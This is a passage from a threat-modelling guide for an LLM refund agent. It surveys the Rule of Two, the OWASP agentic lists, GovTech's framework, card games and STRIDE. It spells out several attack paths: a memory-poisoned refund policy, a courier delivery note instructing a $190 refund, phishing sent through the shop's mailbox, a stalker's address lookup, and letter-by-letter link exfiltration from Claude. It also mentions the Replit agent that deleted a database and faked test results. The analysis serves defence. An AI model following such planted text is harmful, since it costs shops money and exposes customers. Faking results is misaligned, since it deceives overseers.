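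#### From memory to a refund

This attack takes two sessions. The attacker sends a ticket about a small, genuine purchase and claims in it that the shop has agreed to refund one courier's lost parcels without checking the tracking. The agent includes the claim in its case summary. Weeks later, the attacker sends an ordinary complaint about a $190 parcel from that courier. The agent loads the old summary, treats the claim as shop policy, skips the tracking check and issues the refund.

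A filter would find nothing suspicious in the later ticket. Blocking outbound data would not help either, because no data leaves the shop. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes a warning by Google's researchers about this kind of path, in which an agent stores planted text as a "fact" that later affects unrelated sessions.

The shop could have its program save only fixed fields, such as the order number, amount and outcome, so that no text written by a customer is kept. The agent would then lose some useful details, such as a customer's explanation of why their parcels keep going missing. The shop could also make the payment system refuse a lost-parcel refund unless the program itself has obtained the tracking status from the courier.

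#### Paths that need no planted instruction, and narrow outlets

When an agent can read tickets and issue refunds, a customer who wants an undeserved refund may only need to lie, for example by saying that a parcel never arrived. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. That would exclude pressure and trickery, but not a false claim about a parcel, because the claim is relevant to the task. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker, whom customers will sometimes mislead, and recommends fixed limits on what one worker can refund.

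Limits on outlets also need checking for ways around them. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got data out of Anthropic's Claude through its web-fetching tool. The tool could open only addresses the user had typed, a search had returned or pages it had already fetched had linked to. Paul built a page with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another such page, and told Claude to find the user's profile by following them. The sequence of requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. The refund agent's `fetch_web_page` would need a similar limit, with the program building the courier's web address from a tracking number in the order.

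### Is two too many, or too few?

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers changes of state, which his trifecta leaves out. He then objected, in his blog series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), that Meta's diagram had labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even if the agent has no access to private data, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

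Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without sensitive access can make changes only where they would do no serious damage, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on how a team defines "sensitive". If the shop removed `look_up_order` but kept `issue_refund`, a team that thought only of private data might approve the agent, although a stranger's ticket could still trigger a payment. On Ayzenberg's reading, the payment system is sensitive, so the agent still has all three properties. Teams should therefore count as sensitive any system that can be used to pay, publish, delete or speak for the company, including the shop's mailbox, because customers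 trust messages from it.

Others might call the rule too strict now that models resist injection better. Willison reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned of three Claude models in its coding tool's automatic mode. The attempts used 72 scenarios Anthropic had not seen. He would like more independent confirmation and suggests that an attacker could still disguise a malicious software package as a routine setup step.

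Earlier near-zero results have misled people. Willison also describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences, revising their attacks as they went, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. A shop using a strong recent model may well face much lower odds of a successful attack than Zhao and colleagues measured in 2025, but it can't assume that a result for Anthropic's coding tool applies to its own refund agent. It still seems sensible to keep the rule for an agent that handles money.

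### What the checks cannot see

Meta presents the rule as a partial defence that does not cover spam, agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection such as false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta expects some uses to fit the rule poorly, such as background processes where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

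Both checks assume an attacker, so they do little to prevent honest mistakes. Google's researchers give the example of an agent that is asked to email "Mike" and emails the wrong Mike. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an action can be dangerous even when every input is trustworthy. The refund agent could pay twice because the payment system was slow to confirm the first refund, and no check on untrusted input would prevent that.

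The checks also show only whether an agent has a kind of access, not how much. They give the same result for an agent that can open one customer's orders and an agent that can open everyone's, so the inventory is the better place to look for excess access. For example, Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

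Compromised tools are harder to find, because the checks rely on what the team believes each tool does. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) studies MCP tools with hidden functions, which can arrive in a signed release, an authenticated update or a dependency. In one test case, the only change in a release is a new version of a dependency. If the refund agent's `read_ticket` secretly sent copies of tickets elsewhere, the team would still list it as a tool with no outlet.

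Memory can also hide a dangerous combination by spreading it over two sessions. Suppose one of the shop's sessions reads tickets and saves summaries, without access to orders or payments. Another loads the summaries, looks up orders and pays refunds, but never opens a ticket or a web page. If the team treated the memory as its own trusted data, each session would have only two properties, yet a stranger's text could still cause a payment. *ASTELD* (2026) describes a similar danger in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, where an attacker's instructions can alter the agent's memory files and survive a restart. The shop can catch the problem by treating the memory as untrusted input in every session that loads it, unless the program has removed all outside text.

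## Running a short threat session with lists and cards

The pairs of sources and outlets show where an attack on the refund agent could start and end. They leave out much of what the people who work with the agent know, such as which lies customers already tell or what happens when the payment company responds slowly. A team can pool that knowledge in a session of about an hour, using a list or a deck of cards to prompt ideas.

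### The hour

Three to six people are enough. For the refund agent, these would be the developer who connected the tools, the product owner, someone who answers tickets and, if the company has them, a payments developer and a security specialist. One of them runs the session, which mostly means watching the clock and making sure everyone speaks.

They bring the one-page description, the table of sources and outlets, and a few real tickets, including some odd ones. Having the description ready saves time, since Shostack (2022) allows 5 to 15 minutes for drawing the system before a game of Elevation of Privilege.

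The developer explains the page in five minutes. Everyone then spends five minutes writing down threats alone before seeing a list, because reading one first may crowd out other ideas. The group spends the next half hour on the prompts from the lists and cards, and the last twenty minutes finishing the record and choosing owners. It can design fixes later, since that takes longer.

The team records four things for each threat:

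- the actor, and what access they need, since "anyone with an email address" is more worrying than "a warehouse employee";
- the path from the input to the harmful result, naming the tools in order;
- the harm, in money or in what happens to a person;
- the owner, a named person who will come back with a decision by a set date.

Teams are probably most tempted to skip naming an owner, because the conversation feels finished without one. If nobody can explain how a threat could happen, the team can note it as a question for the developer and move on.

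### OWASP's two lists

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a ready-made set of prompts for a threat session. OWASP (2025), an online community led by a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, released it on 9 December with input from more than 100 contributors. Members of Microsoft's red team, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, helped review the list. The descriptions below are based on Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

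OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) has a longer list of 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, each with a description, attack scenarios and countermeasures. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that OWASP updated the longer list to match the Top 10. The last column pairs threats from the two lists by their descriptions, and some matches are loose.

| Top 10 entry | What goes wrong | Closest threats on the longer list |
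|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | T2 Tool misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits delegated trust or inherited credentials | T3 Privilege compromise, T9 Identity spoofing, T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems |
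| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, plugin, agent or update is malicious or compromised | T17 Supply chain compromise |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that does damage | T11 Unexpected remote code execution |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text biases later decisions | T1 Memory poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone fakes, intercepts or alters messages between agents | T12 Agent communication poisoning, T16 Insecure protocol abuse |
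| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows | T5 Cascading hallucinations |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve something unsafe or reveal information because they trust the agent | T10 Overwhelming human reviewers, T15 Human manipulation |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent drifts or falls under an attacker's control and acts outside its purpose | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours, T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems |

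Two threats on the longer list have no close match in the Top 10. T4, resource overload, covers attackers who exhaust an agent's computing power or its quota with an outside service. T8, repudiation and untraceability, covers actions that nobody can trace. The refund agent already has this problem because it shares a key with the warehouse software. A team that uses only the Top 10 should add both threats.

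Seventeen threats are a lot to cover in half an hour, so the longer list includes six questions to narrow them down. The team asks whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people to function, and works with other agents. The refund agent works alone, so the team can skip the group of threats about multi-agent systems. Nobody approves the agent's refunds, so a team thinking only of approvals would answer no to the question about people and skip human manipulation, even though the agent writes to customers all day.

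The longer list also includes worked threat models, and the one on employee expense claims is closest to the shop's case. In one of its attacks, someone keeps submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent, which flagged them at first, treats them as normal. In another, an attacker floods reviewers with thousands of trivial approval requests so that they approve a large one without checking it properly. Elsewhere, the list describes a customer-service attack that plants false refund policies in shared memory, which is very close to the shop's path from memory to refund.

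Sotiropoulos and his co-authors, who helped lead the work on the Top 10, call its risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but they name an incident for only six of the ten entries, and some of those incidents did little or no harm. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and the destructive prompt that an attacker slipped into Amazon's Q coding assistant did not run as intended. The Replit incident was more serious because a coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure.

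OWASP classifies these incidents inconsistently. Its launch article puts Amazon Q under tool misuse and Replit under rogue agents, while its longer list puts both under supply chain attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) matched 451 incidents to the Top 10 and placed 350 of them under more than one entry. Because such overlap is common, a team should write a threat down under whichever entry prompted it rather than spend the session arguing about categories.

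### Three entries and the refund agent

To use an entry, the team asks who could make it happen here, and through which tool. For tool misuse, OWASP gives the example of an attacker who gets a booking system to reserve 500 seats instead of one. The developer of the refund agent would check what `issue_refund` accepts and find a limit of $200 per call. The person who answers tickets might remember customers who complain repeatedly about the same parcel. The team can combine these facts to identify a threat. A customer buys a $150 coat and sends three tickets, saying that it came late, is the wrong colour and has a torn seam. The agent refunds $80 each time, so the customer gets $240 back for a $150 coat without any call reaching the limit.

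Human–agent trust exploitation can target customers as well as staff who approve payments. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on the Top 10, gives a staff example in which an assistant says it has verified a supplier payment against policy. The check relied on a poisoned memory entry, and a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment. The refund agent has no approver to fool at present, but customers trust its emails. An attacker who knows a customer's email address could send a ticket asking the agent to reply to that address and include a link to "photos of the damage". If the agent complies, the customer gets an email from the shop's real mailbox with a link to a fake login page.

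Insecure inter-agent communication does not apply, because the refund agent exchanges no messages with other agents. The team can write "one agent only" beside the entry and move on. If the shop later splits the agent into one that reads tickets and another that acts, the team should return to this entry.

### Deriving risks from what the agent can do

OWASP's lists mostly describe attacks. The Agentic Risk and Capability framework, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, starts from the agent and also covers failures without an attacker. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, look for risks in three places:

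- components, which are the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory;
- design, which covers how agents are connected, who can access what, and how staff monitor the system;
- capabilities, which are the kinds of action the agent can take by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability. Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse capabilities rather than tools because several tools can do the same job and a single connector may allow many actions. They also think laypeople find it easier to reason about actions than about technical parts.

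To derive a risk, the team takes one of these elements and asks how it could fail. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or other resource may malfunction. The team then works out what safety or security harm would follow. For example, an outsider could exploit the agent's internet access by placing prompt injections on malicious websites. Some combinations of element and failure make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the instructions. Khoo and colleagues, whose draft register has 46 risks, suggest keeping only those that research or real cases support.

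The `issue_refund` tool gives the refund agent the capability called business transactions, which has two entries in the register. One is the unauthorised execution of transactions. Of the three kinds of failure that could cause it, only manipulation by an outsider needs an attacker, as in the example of the three complaints about one coat. The agent could also misread a ticket and refund the wrong order, or pay twice because the payment company did not confirm the first refund.

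The other entry, leaked transaction credentials, is of little use here as a question about the model. The program adds the key after the model requests a call, so the key never enters the model's input and the model can't reveal it in response to a ticket. The team should record this as an assumption for the developer to confirm.

Working through the whole register takes longer. In Khoo and colleagues' example, a research assistant that searches the web starts with 38 applicable risks, so even a minute on each would use up most of the session. A company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below its chosen thresholds. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten risks remain, and the developers have to apply or adapt 17 controls. The example may be based on an earlier draft, because two of the ten risk codes do not appear in the published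 register and the paper's own scoring marks another as not relevant.

The thresholds need care too. A leak of every customer's address might score 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, and those settings would exclude it. In Khoo and colleagues' other example, an agent that builds web apps, both thresholds are 3, so the leak would be kept.

The framework is meant for a central governance team that gives developers forms to fill in and checks their answers. A product team with an hour can use the part on capabilities and skip the scoring. The rest may be useful later, since IMDA's framework refers readers to GovTech's for sample controls, as Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* notes. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework empirically, and they say much the same of OWASP's longer list in their comparison table.

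### Cards and role play

Some people have little to say when a colleague reads out a list of threats. Elevation of Privilege, Shostack's card game, gives each of them a turn. The deck has six suits, one for each STRIDE category, and each card has a hint about a possible attack. On their turn, players try to connect the hint on a card to something in the system diagram. Someone who knows little about security can work from the hint and ask the others what it means.

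The eight of information disclosure, for example, describes how an attacker could get at data through a search index or a log. Someone reviewing the refund agent would then ask whether the program logs whole prompts, which contain customers' addresses, and who can read those logs. The table of sources and outlets would not have led to this question, because logging doesn't involve any of the agent's tools.

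A game with an introduction and a practice round fills the whole session, so it would replace the prompts from OWASP and GovTech. Shostack lists several variants, including OWASP's Cornucopia and F-Secure's Elevation of Privacy, but they were made for conventional software and privacy. A team that wants cards about agents can copy the ten OWASP entries onto index cards, deal them out and have each player find an attack path for their cards.

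Security Fictions is a role-playing game that needs no deck. One person plays an attacker with a particular goal, such as impersonating another user or finding out where someone is. An engineer plays an insider who wants to help the attacker, and the two work out how to achieve the goal. Shostack thinks the game works partly because the players have permission to set ethics aside, which lets them talk openly about harm. The game takes only a few minutes to explain, but someone has to write the scenarios beforehand.

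In an exploratory trial, software developers, some without security training, came up with realistic threats. One player, a user interface designer, found a way to impersonate someone using Unicode characters that look like others. Shostack notes that common methods may miss social threats, especially those that harm users rather than the company.

At the shop, the facilitator could play a man trying to find a former partner who has moved. The developer, as his helper, might suggest writing a ticket in her name, from an email address that resembles hers, to ask which delivery address the shop has on file. The ticket sounds like an ordinary question and contains no hidden instructions, and the agent can look up any order. A team thinking about refunds and stolen databases could easily overlook this threat, though it may harm one person more than any false refund harms the shop.

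After the session, part of the record might look like this, with people's names in place of their roles.

| Actor | Path | Harm | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with a real order | Several tickets about one order, then `issue_refund` for each | The shop pays back more than the customer spent | Payments developer |
| Anyone who knows a customer's email address | A ticket containing a link, then `send_email` to that customer | The customer enters a password on a fake page | Developer who connected the tools |
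| No attacker | The payment company fails to confirm a refund, then a second `issue_refund` | The shop pays twice | Payments developer |
| A former partner | A ticket in the customer's name, then `look_up_order` and `send_email` | A stalker learns where she lives | Product owner |

### The case for fast and cheap

Shostack defends such methods by imagining a chart that places each flaw by how much knowledge of the system and how much security expertise a person needs to find it. Light flaws, as he calls them, require little of one or both. If these are common, developers can find many of them in an hour, because they already know the system and need only modest security knowledge. For example, once they learn that functions for opening files often accept network addresses, they can check every place where their program opens a file.

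The argument also depends on the usual alternative being no analysis. Shostack gives no figures for how common that is, but it is plausible for a small team with a release date. He assumes that developers have limited patience for security work, so they are more likely to agree to a smaller request.

Shostack's anecdotes about Elevation of Privilege range from players as young as six to companies that hold weekly sessions. For Security Fictions he has only the exploratory trial. His third case, a lightweight code scanner called Semgrep, is not a threat-modelling method, and he measures its success mainly by how often people contribute to it and by a list of eight known vulnerabilities. None of the three cases includes a comparison between a light method and a fuller one on the same system, or a count of what the players missed. Shostack calls the work "highly preliminary" and mentions that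 flaws might be spread evenly across his chart, in which case an hour with developers would find a much smaller share of them.

ForcedLeak, the Salesforce flaw, suggests that a single attack on an agent can involve both kinds of flaw. Anyone who knew the product could have said that strangers fill in the web form and an agent later reads what they wrote. Spotting that one of the trusted domains had expired probably took more security knowledge. A short session could have found the first problem and prompted a fix before anyone knew about the second. However, this is one case picked with hindsight, and it doesn't show how flaws are distributed in general.

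Shostack also considers the worry that lightweight methods will replace thorough ones, and replies that cheap clothes do not stop people from buying designer ones. The comparison is weak because shoppers can see the difference in quality, but a team cannot see the threats it missed. A manager with a completed record from a one-hour session may reasonably think the job is done, so the record should show how long the session took and whether a security specialist attended.

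### Do lists narrow the search?

A list contains only threats that someone has already thought of, and a team may stop looking when it reaches the end. OWASP's Top 10 is also narrow by design. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits it with turning scattered research into testable categories, but criticises it for covering only the most prominent risks and giving too little detail on how attacks unfold. Cisco has a rival framework, so its criticism calls for some caution. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds gaps even across OWASP's wider set of documents, including attacks on graphics processors and on agents that keep learning while in use. These two kinds of attack hardly matter to a team that rents its model from a supplier.

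By contrast, *The Agent Incident Registry* suggests that the Top 10 is unlikely to omit a common type of agent failure. All 451 incidents within the list's scope fitted at least one entry, and the 36 outside it mostly involved older, non-generative systems for perception and planning. But the registry's staff already knew what had happened when they matched incidents to entries, and the entries are broad. Agent goal hijack, for example, covers any case in which an attacker's content redirects what an agent does. A team could agree that this entry applies and still not think of the ticket from a former partner.

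In a short session, vague categories are probably a bigger problem than missing ones. A broad entry becomes useful only when someone names the actor and the path, which depends on what the participants know. GovTech's advice to keep only risks backed by research or real cases makes its register more credible, but excludes threats that are new or specific to one company.

More elaborate methods are not an easy alternative for a team without specialists. OWASP chose not to build its longer list around a formal method because methodologies can put newcomers off. It recommends MAESTRO, a layered method that also has a 30-minute version, to those who want more structure. Khoo and colleagues consider even OWASP's list too complex for developers without security training.

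A team can record whether each threat came from the five minutes alone, a list, a card or general conversation. If nearly every threat comes from the list after several sessions, the list may be limiting what the team finds, and the team should start the next session with a role-play or invite somebody from another department.

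## Analysing each component with STRIDE

Participants in a threat modelling session find only the threats they happen to think of. If an agent handles money, its team may want a procedure that makes them examine every part of the system, including the dull ones. They can do this by drawing a diagram of the system and applying the six categories of Microsoft's STRIDE to each element.

Shostack explains in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* why the company moved in this direction. Brainstorming may work for experts, but even their results are hard to repeat and may be incomplete. Advice such as "think like an attacker" meant little to many engineers, and Shostack compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef.

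### Drawing the refund agent

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element: outside parties (people or systems beyond the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (data at rest) and the flows between them. The team then adds trust boundaries as dotted lines.

The refund agent's diagram has 19 elements. The outside parties are the customer, the courier's website and the payment company. One process is the agent itself, meaning the model and the program that builds its prompts. The other is the tool gateway, a program that receives the model's tool calls, holds the keys and carries out the calls. The data stores are the orders and the memory. Twelve flows connect these elements, one in each direction between:

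- the customer and the gateway (tickets in, emails out);
- the agent and the gateway (tool calls and their results);
- the gateway and the orders (lookups and records);
- the gateway and the courier's website (page requests and pages);
- the gateway and the payment company (refund requests and confirmations);
- the agent and the memory (new case summaries and old ones).

Shostack draws a trust boundary wherever the two sides have different privilege levels. One boundary therefore separates the shop's systems from the three outside parties, and six flows cross it. Another separates the agent, which reads strangers' text, from the gateway, which holds the keys. The memory is on the agent's side because the agent writes to it. This inner boundary protects the shop only if the gateway itself checks each call the model requests.

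*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) gives some rules for checking a diagram. Data should not appear from nowhere or disappear unread, so every store needs a writer and a reader. The refund agent's diagram breaks this rule because it omits the shop's checkout, which writes the orders. Adding the checkout, with one flow in and one out, would create 12 more questions for the team. The team leaves the checkout to a separate threat model but records the assumption that orders contain text written by customers.

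### From 19 elements to 60 questions

Microsoft's teams at first asked about every category for every component. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* recalls how they realised that some combinations made no sense. Nobody can gain extra privileges by attacking a data store, for example, because a store only holds data and has no privileges of its own. The usual table looks like this:

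| Category | What goes wrong | Outside party | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another person or program | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Someone can plausibly deny having done something | Yes | Yes | Only if it holds a log | |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they should not see | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
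| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | | Yes | | |
| **Categories per element** | | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Elements in the refund agent** | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| **Element-category pairs** | | 6 | 12 | 6 | 36 |

The refund agent has 60 pairs. If the shop also used the memory as its log of refunds, repudiation would apply to the memory and the total would be 61.

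Each pair identifies a threat to consider, which may turn out not to matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* says that a team may not care about some of the threats to which a data flow is exposed. The table also reflects experience with a particular kind of software. It came from an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities, and Shostack does not claim that it applies everywhere. He says it concentrates on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates.

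A team can use threat trees to turn a pair into specific attacks. The trees in Shostack (2014), *Threat Trees*, are also organised by element and category. The root of each tree is a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and the leaves are possible ways to carry it out. After Hernan and colleagues had gone through all the elements of a system that collects sales figures, a leaf about replayed messages led them to a threat they had overlooked. A salesperson could submit the same valid figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. The refund agent's team should check whether someone could submit the same valid refund request twice.

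### Four pairs in full

**Spoofing, payment company.** Suppose the payment company reports the result of each refund by sending a message to a web address at the shop. If the gateway accepts any message in the right format, a customer who has just received a refund can send a forged message saying the refund failed. The agent then pays the refund a second time. To prevent this, the gateway should check the payment company's digital signature on every message. The tool inventory lists the payment company as the author of these messages, so a team relying on it would have little reason to look for a forgery.

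**Repudiation, tool gateway.** The gateway sends the payment company an order number and an amount, but nobody records which ticket or tool call led to the refund. If a customer later denies having asked for one, or a warehouse employee uses the shared key to pay a friend, the shop can't determine what happened. The gateway has to save the ticket number and tool call with each refund, in a log that the agent cannot alter. Separate keys aren't enough because they would only identify the program that paid. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context and making each action traceable to particular inputs, agents and tools.

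The short methods would probably overlook the missing ticket number. It causes no financial loss by itself, so it is not an obvious harm to put at the end of an attack path. OWASP's entry on untraceable actions might prompt someone to raise it.

**Denial of service, memory.** Because case summaries never expire, an attacker could fill the store with useless ones by submitting thousands of tickets. Hernan and colleagues note that a full database commonly either stops accepting requests or overwrites old data, and either would disrupt work on genuine cases. The shop can limit the number of tickets from one address and delete summaries after a fixed period.

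**Tampering, page from the courier's website.** Someone between the courier and the shop could change "delivered" to "lost" before the page reaches the gateway. `fetch_web_page` already prevents this by using an encrypted connection that verifies the website's identity. The team therefore marks the pair as handled, which is correct for changes made in transit.

### Reducing the list

Many pairs have the same answer. Four of the refund agent's flows cross no boundary, and someone with access to the shop's network might be able to read any of them. The team can record that threat once and list the four flows it covers. Microsoft's documentation calls this "reduction".

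Merging records by threat is safer than merging them by connection. The two flows between the agent and the memory use the same connection, but only one brings text from old tickets back into the prompt. If the team merged the two flows completely, it could lose that difference.

Hernan and colleagues also advise spending more effort on exposed flows than on internal ones, without ignoring the internal ones. They accept duplicates and see little point in arguing about whether a threat is tampering or denial of service. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool can work out the pairs from a diagram. Even so, analysing 60 pairs at five minutes each takes five hours, not including the time needed to write up the threats properly.

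### How an injection gets through

Suppose the courier lets recipients add a delivery note, which appears on its genuine tracking page. A customer writes a note saying that the parcel is lost and that the shop's support agent must refund $190 without further checks. The agent fetches the page and follows the instruction.

None of the relevant pairs clearly covers this, so the team can give an acceptable answer for each one and the shop still loses $190. The website is genuine, so nobody has spoofed it. The page contains no secrets and arrives as the courier sent it, so nobody has tampered with the flow. The agent is allowed to call `issue_refund`, and the gateway receives a valid request for less than $200, so nobody appears to have gained a new privilege.

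Prompt injection is arguably elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues put buffer overflows in that category. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's overlong input makes a program run the attacker's code, and an instruction in a prompt has a similar effect. The comparison is reasonable, but it mainly helps an analyst who already knows about prompt injection. Someone who asks the usual question, whether anyone gained a permission they lacked, will answer no.

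The procedure also examines elements separately, but the harm here comes from a chain of flows. Long before language models had tools, Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show that individually safe components remain safe together, and observed that threats often appear only when systems are joined. Microsoft's 2026 guidance reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at the systems' most obvious boundaries.

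Published analyses do not agree on how to classify such attacks. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, then applied STRIDE to four types of system. It classified a malicious email that makes an agent execute hidden instructions as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Putting one attack in four of the six categories gives a team little help in choosing a control. A malicious web page that changes the behaviour of a cloud application got only the first three labels, although it works in much the same way. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applied STRIDE to five components of an MCP system and put most threats under tampering and information disclosure.

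### Redefining the categories or adding one

One remedy is to keep STRIDE's six letters and change what they mean, which Moia and colleagues do cautiously. They count manipulation of a model's inputs and outputs as tampering, and they count attacks that go undiscovered because of inadequate logging or authentication as repudiation.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) changes STRIDE's definitions more. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, information disclosure becomes recovering training data through repeated questions, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. These definitions suit a company that trains models better than they suit the shop, which rents its model and can do little about poisoned training data. A leak of customers' addresses through `send_email` also no longer clearly fits any category.

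Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their framework on one chatbot in a test environment. They wrote 50 attack prompts and ran each three times, before and after adding defences. The attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Cleaning retrieved text and marking it as data helped against those prompts, but the test doesn't show whether the new categories find more threats than the old ones, because nobody analysed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE.

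*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source code audit of agent software, makes a smaller change that is more useful here. It divides tampering into untrusted text that enters the prompt and controlled values that reach the code for running tools. Each problem has to be handled by a different component. In the refund agent, the program that builds the prompt handles the delivery note, and the gateway handles the amount and email address that the model supplies.

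The other remedy is to add a seventh category. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe tool calls. The original six keep their meanings, so the forged payment notice and the untraceable refund stay in the same categories. The extra work is small. If the refund agent's team checked the agent, the gateway and the memory for the new category, it would add only three pairs, for a total of 63.

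Each entry under "A" needs to name the source of the text and the outlet it could reach. Otherwise, the team could write "prompt injection" once and move on. The team already has these sources and outlets in its 12 pairs from the access check.

ASTRIDE is also a program that produces threat models from diagrams. Three image-reading models each propose threats, and a language model combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 artificially generated records and kept a sixth for testing. For their evaluation, they present error curves from training and examples of output. The error was consistently higher on diagrams held back from training, which they acknowledge as a sign of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). In one example, a model that had flagged only prompt injection before training also found context poisoning and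 unsafe tool calls afterwards.

The ASTRIDE paper reports no precision or recall and no comparison with human analysts or ordinary STRIDE, so its claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy has little support. The evaluation also provides almost no evidence on whether people would benefit from a seventh category. The case for adding that category rests on reasoning, but for the refund agent that reasoning seems stronger than the case for redefining the other six.

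*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) leaves STRIDE unchanged and adds a separate list for the parts of a system that use a language model. The eight items are prompt injection, hallucination, treating the model as human, answers nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. Shostack sees no need to extend data flow diagrams for language models or MCP servers. He intends the list to prompt ideas rather than classify them, which avoids the disputes over labels. He suggests that teams try it but offers no test results. At the shop, the over-reliance item could lead someone to ask why the model alone decides on refunds.

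### What students found and missed

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well people carry out the procedure. The study involved 57 master's students in computer science, but its main figures come from 41 of them, who worked in ten teams. They analysed all or part of an online publishing system for newspapers that had no security controls yet. They had lectures on STRIDE, a four-hour supervised session and about ten days to finish at home.

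The teams spent an average of 25.1 hours each, summed across all members. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour of identification, or 0.9 including documentation time. On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of real threats that a team found, averaged 0.36.

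Individual teams' results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. Spending more time did not reliably help. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, and the students generally did not realise how much they had missed. Finding STRIDE easy may therefore be a sign that a team has missed threats.

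Recall also has a narrow meaning in this study. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked if it was in Microsoft's threat trees, applied to the system and did not appear in the team's report. The students could refer to those trees, so the result shows how hard it is to work through a long catalogue, not how many real attacks the catalogue covers. A team could have perfect recall and still miss prompt injection, because the catalogue predates it.

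The following year, the other 16 students added login and permission controls to the system before analysing it. Their four teams drew much larger diagrams and took 73.75 hours on average. Productivity fell to 0.5 correct threats per hour, precision to 0.76 and recall to 0.31. The work seemed to improve their security requirements. Beforehand they had assumed that the system could identify its users, but afterwards they specified session time limits and asked how customers would know they were dealing with the real system. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were four teams and no control group.

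Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared the element-by-element procedure with one that analyses interactions, such as a sensor sending data to a control unit. They assigned 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, to one of the variants and gave them about two hours to analyse a home-monitoring system. The element teams found 2.5 correct threats per hour with a precision of 0.40, compared with 3.57 and 0.43 for the interaction teams. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study could not show that the variants were equivalent. In the original experiment, with 110 students, the element teams did slightly better on both measures.

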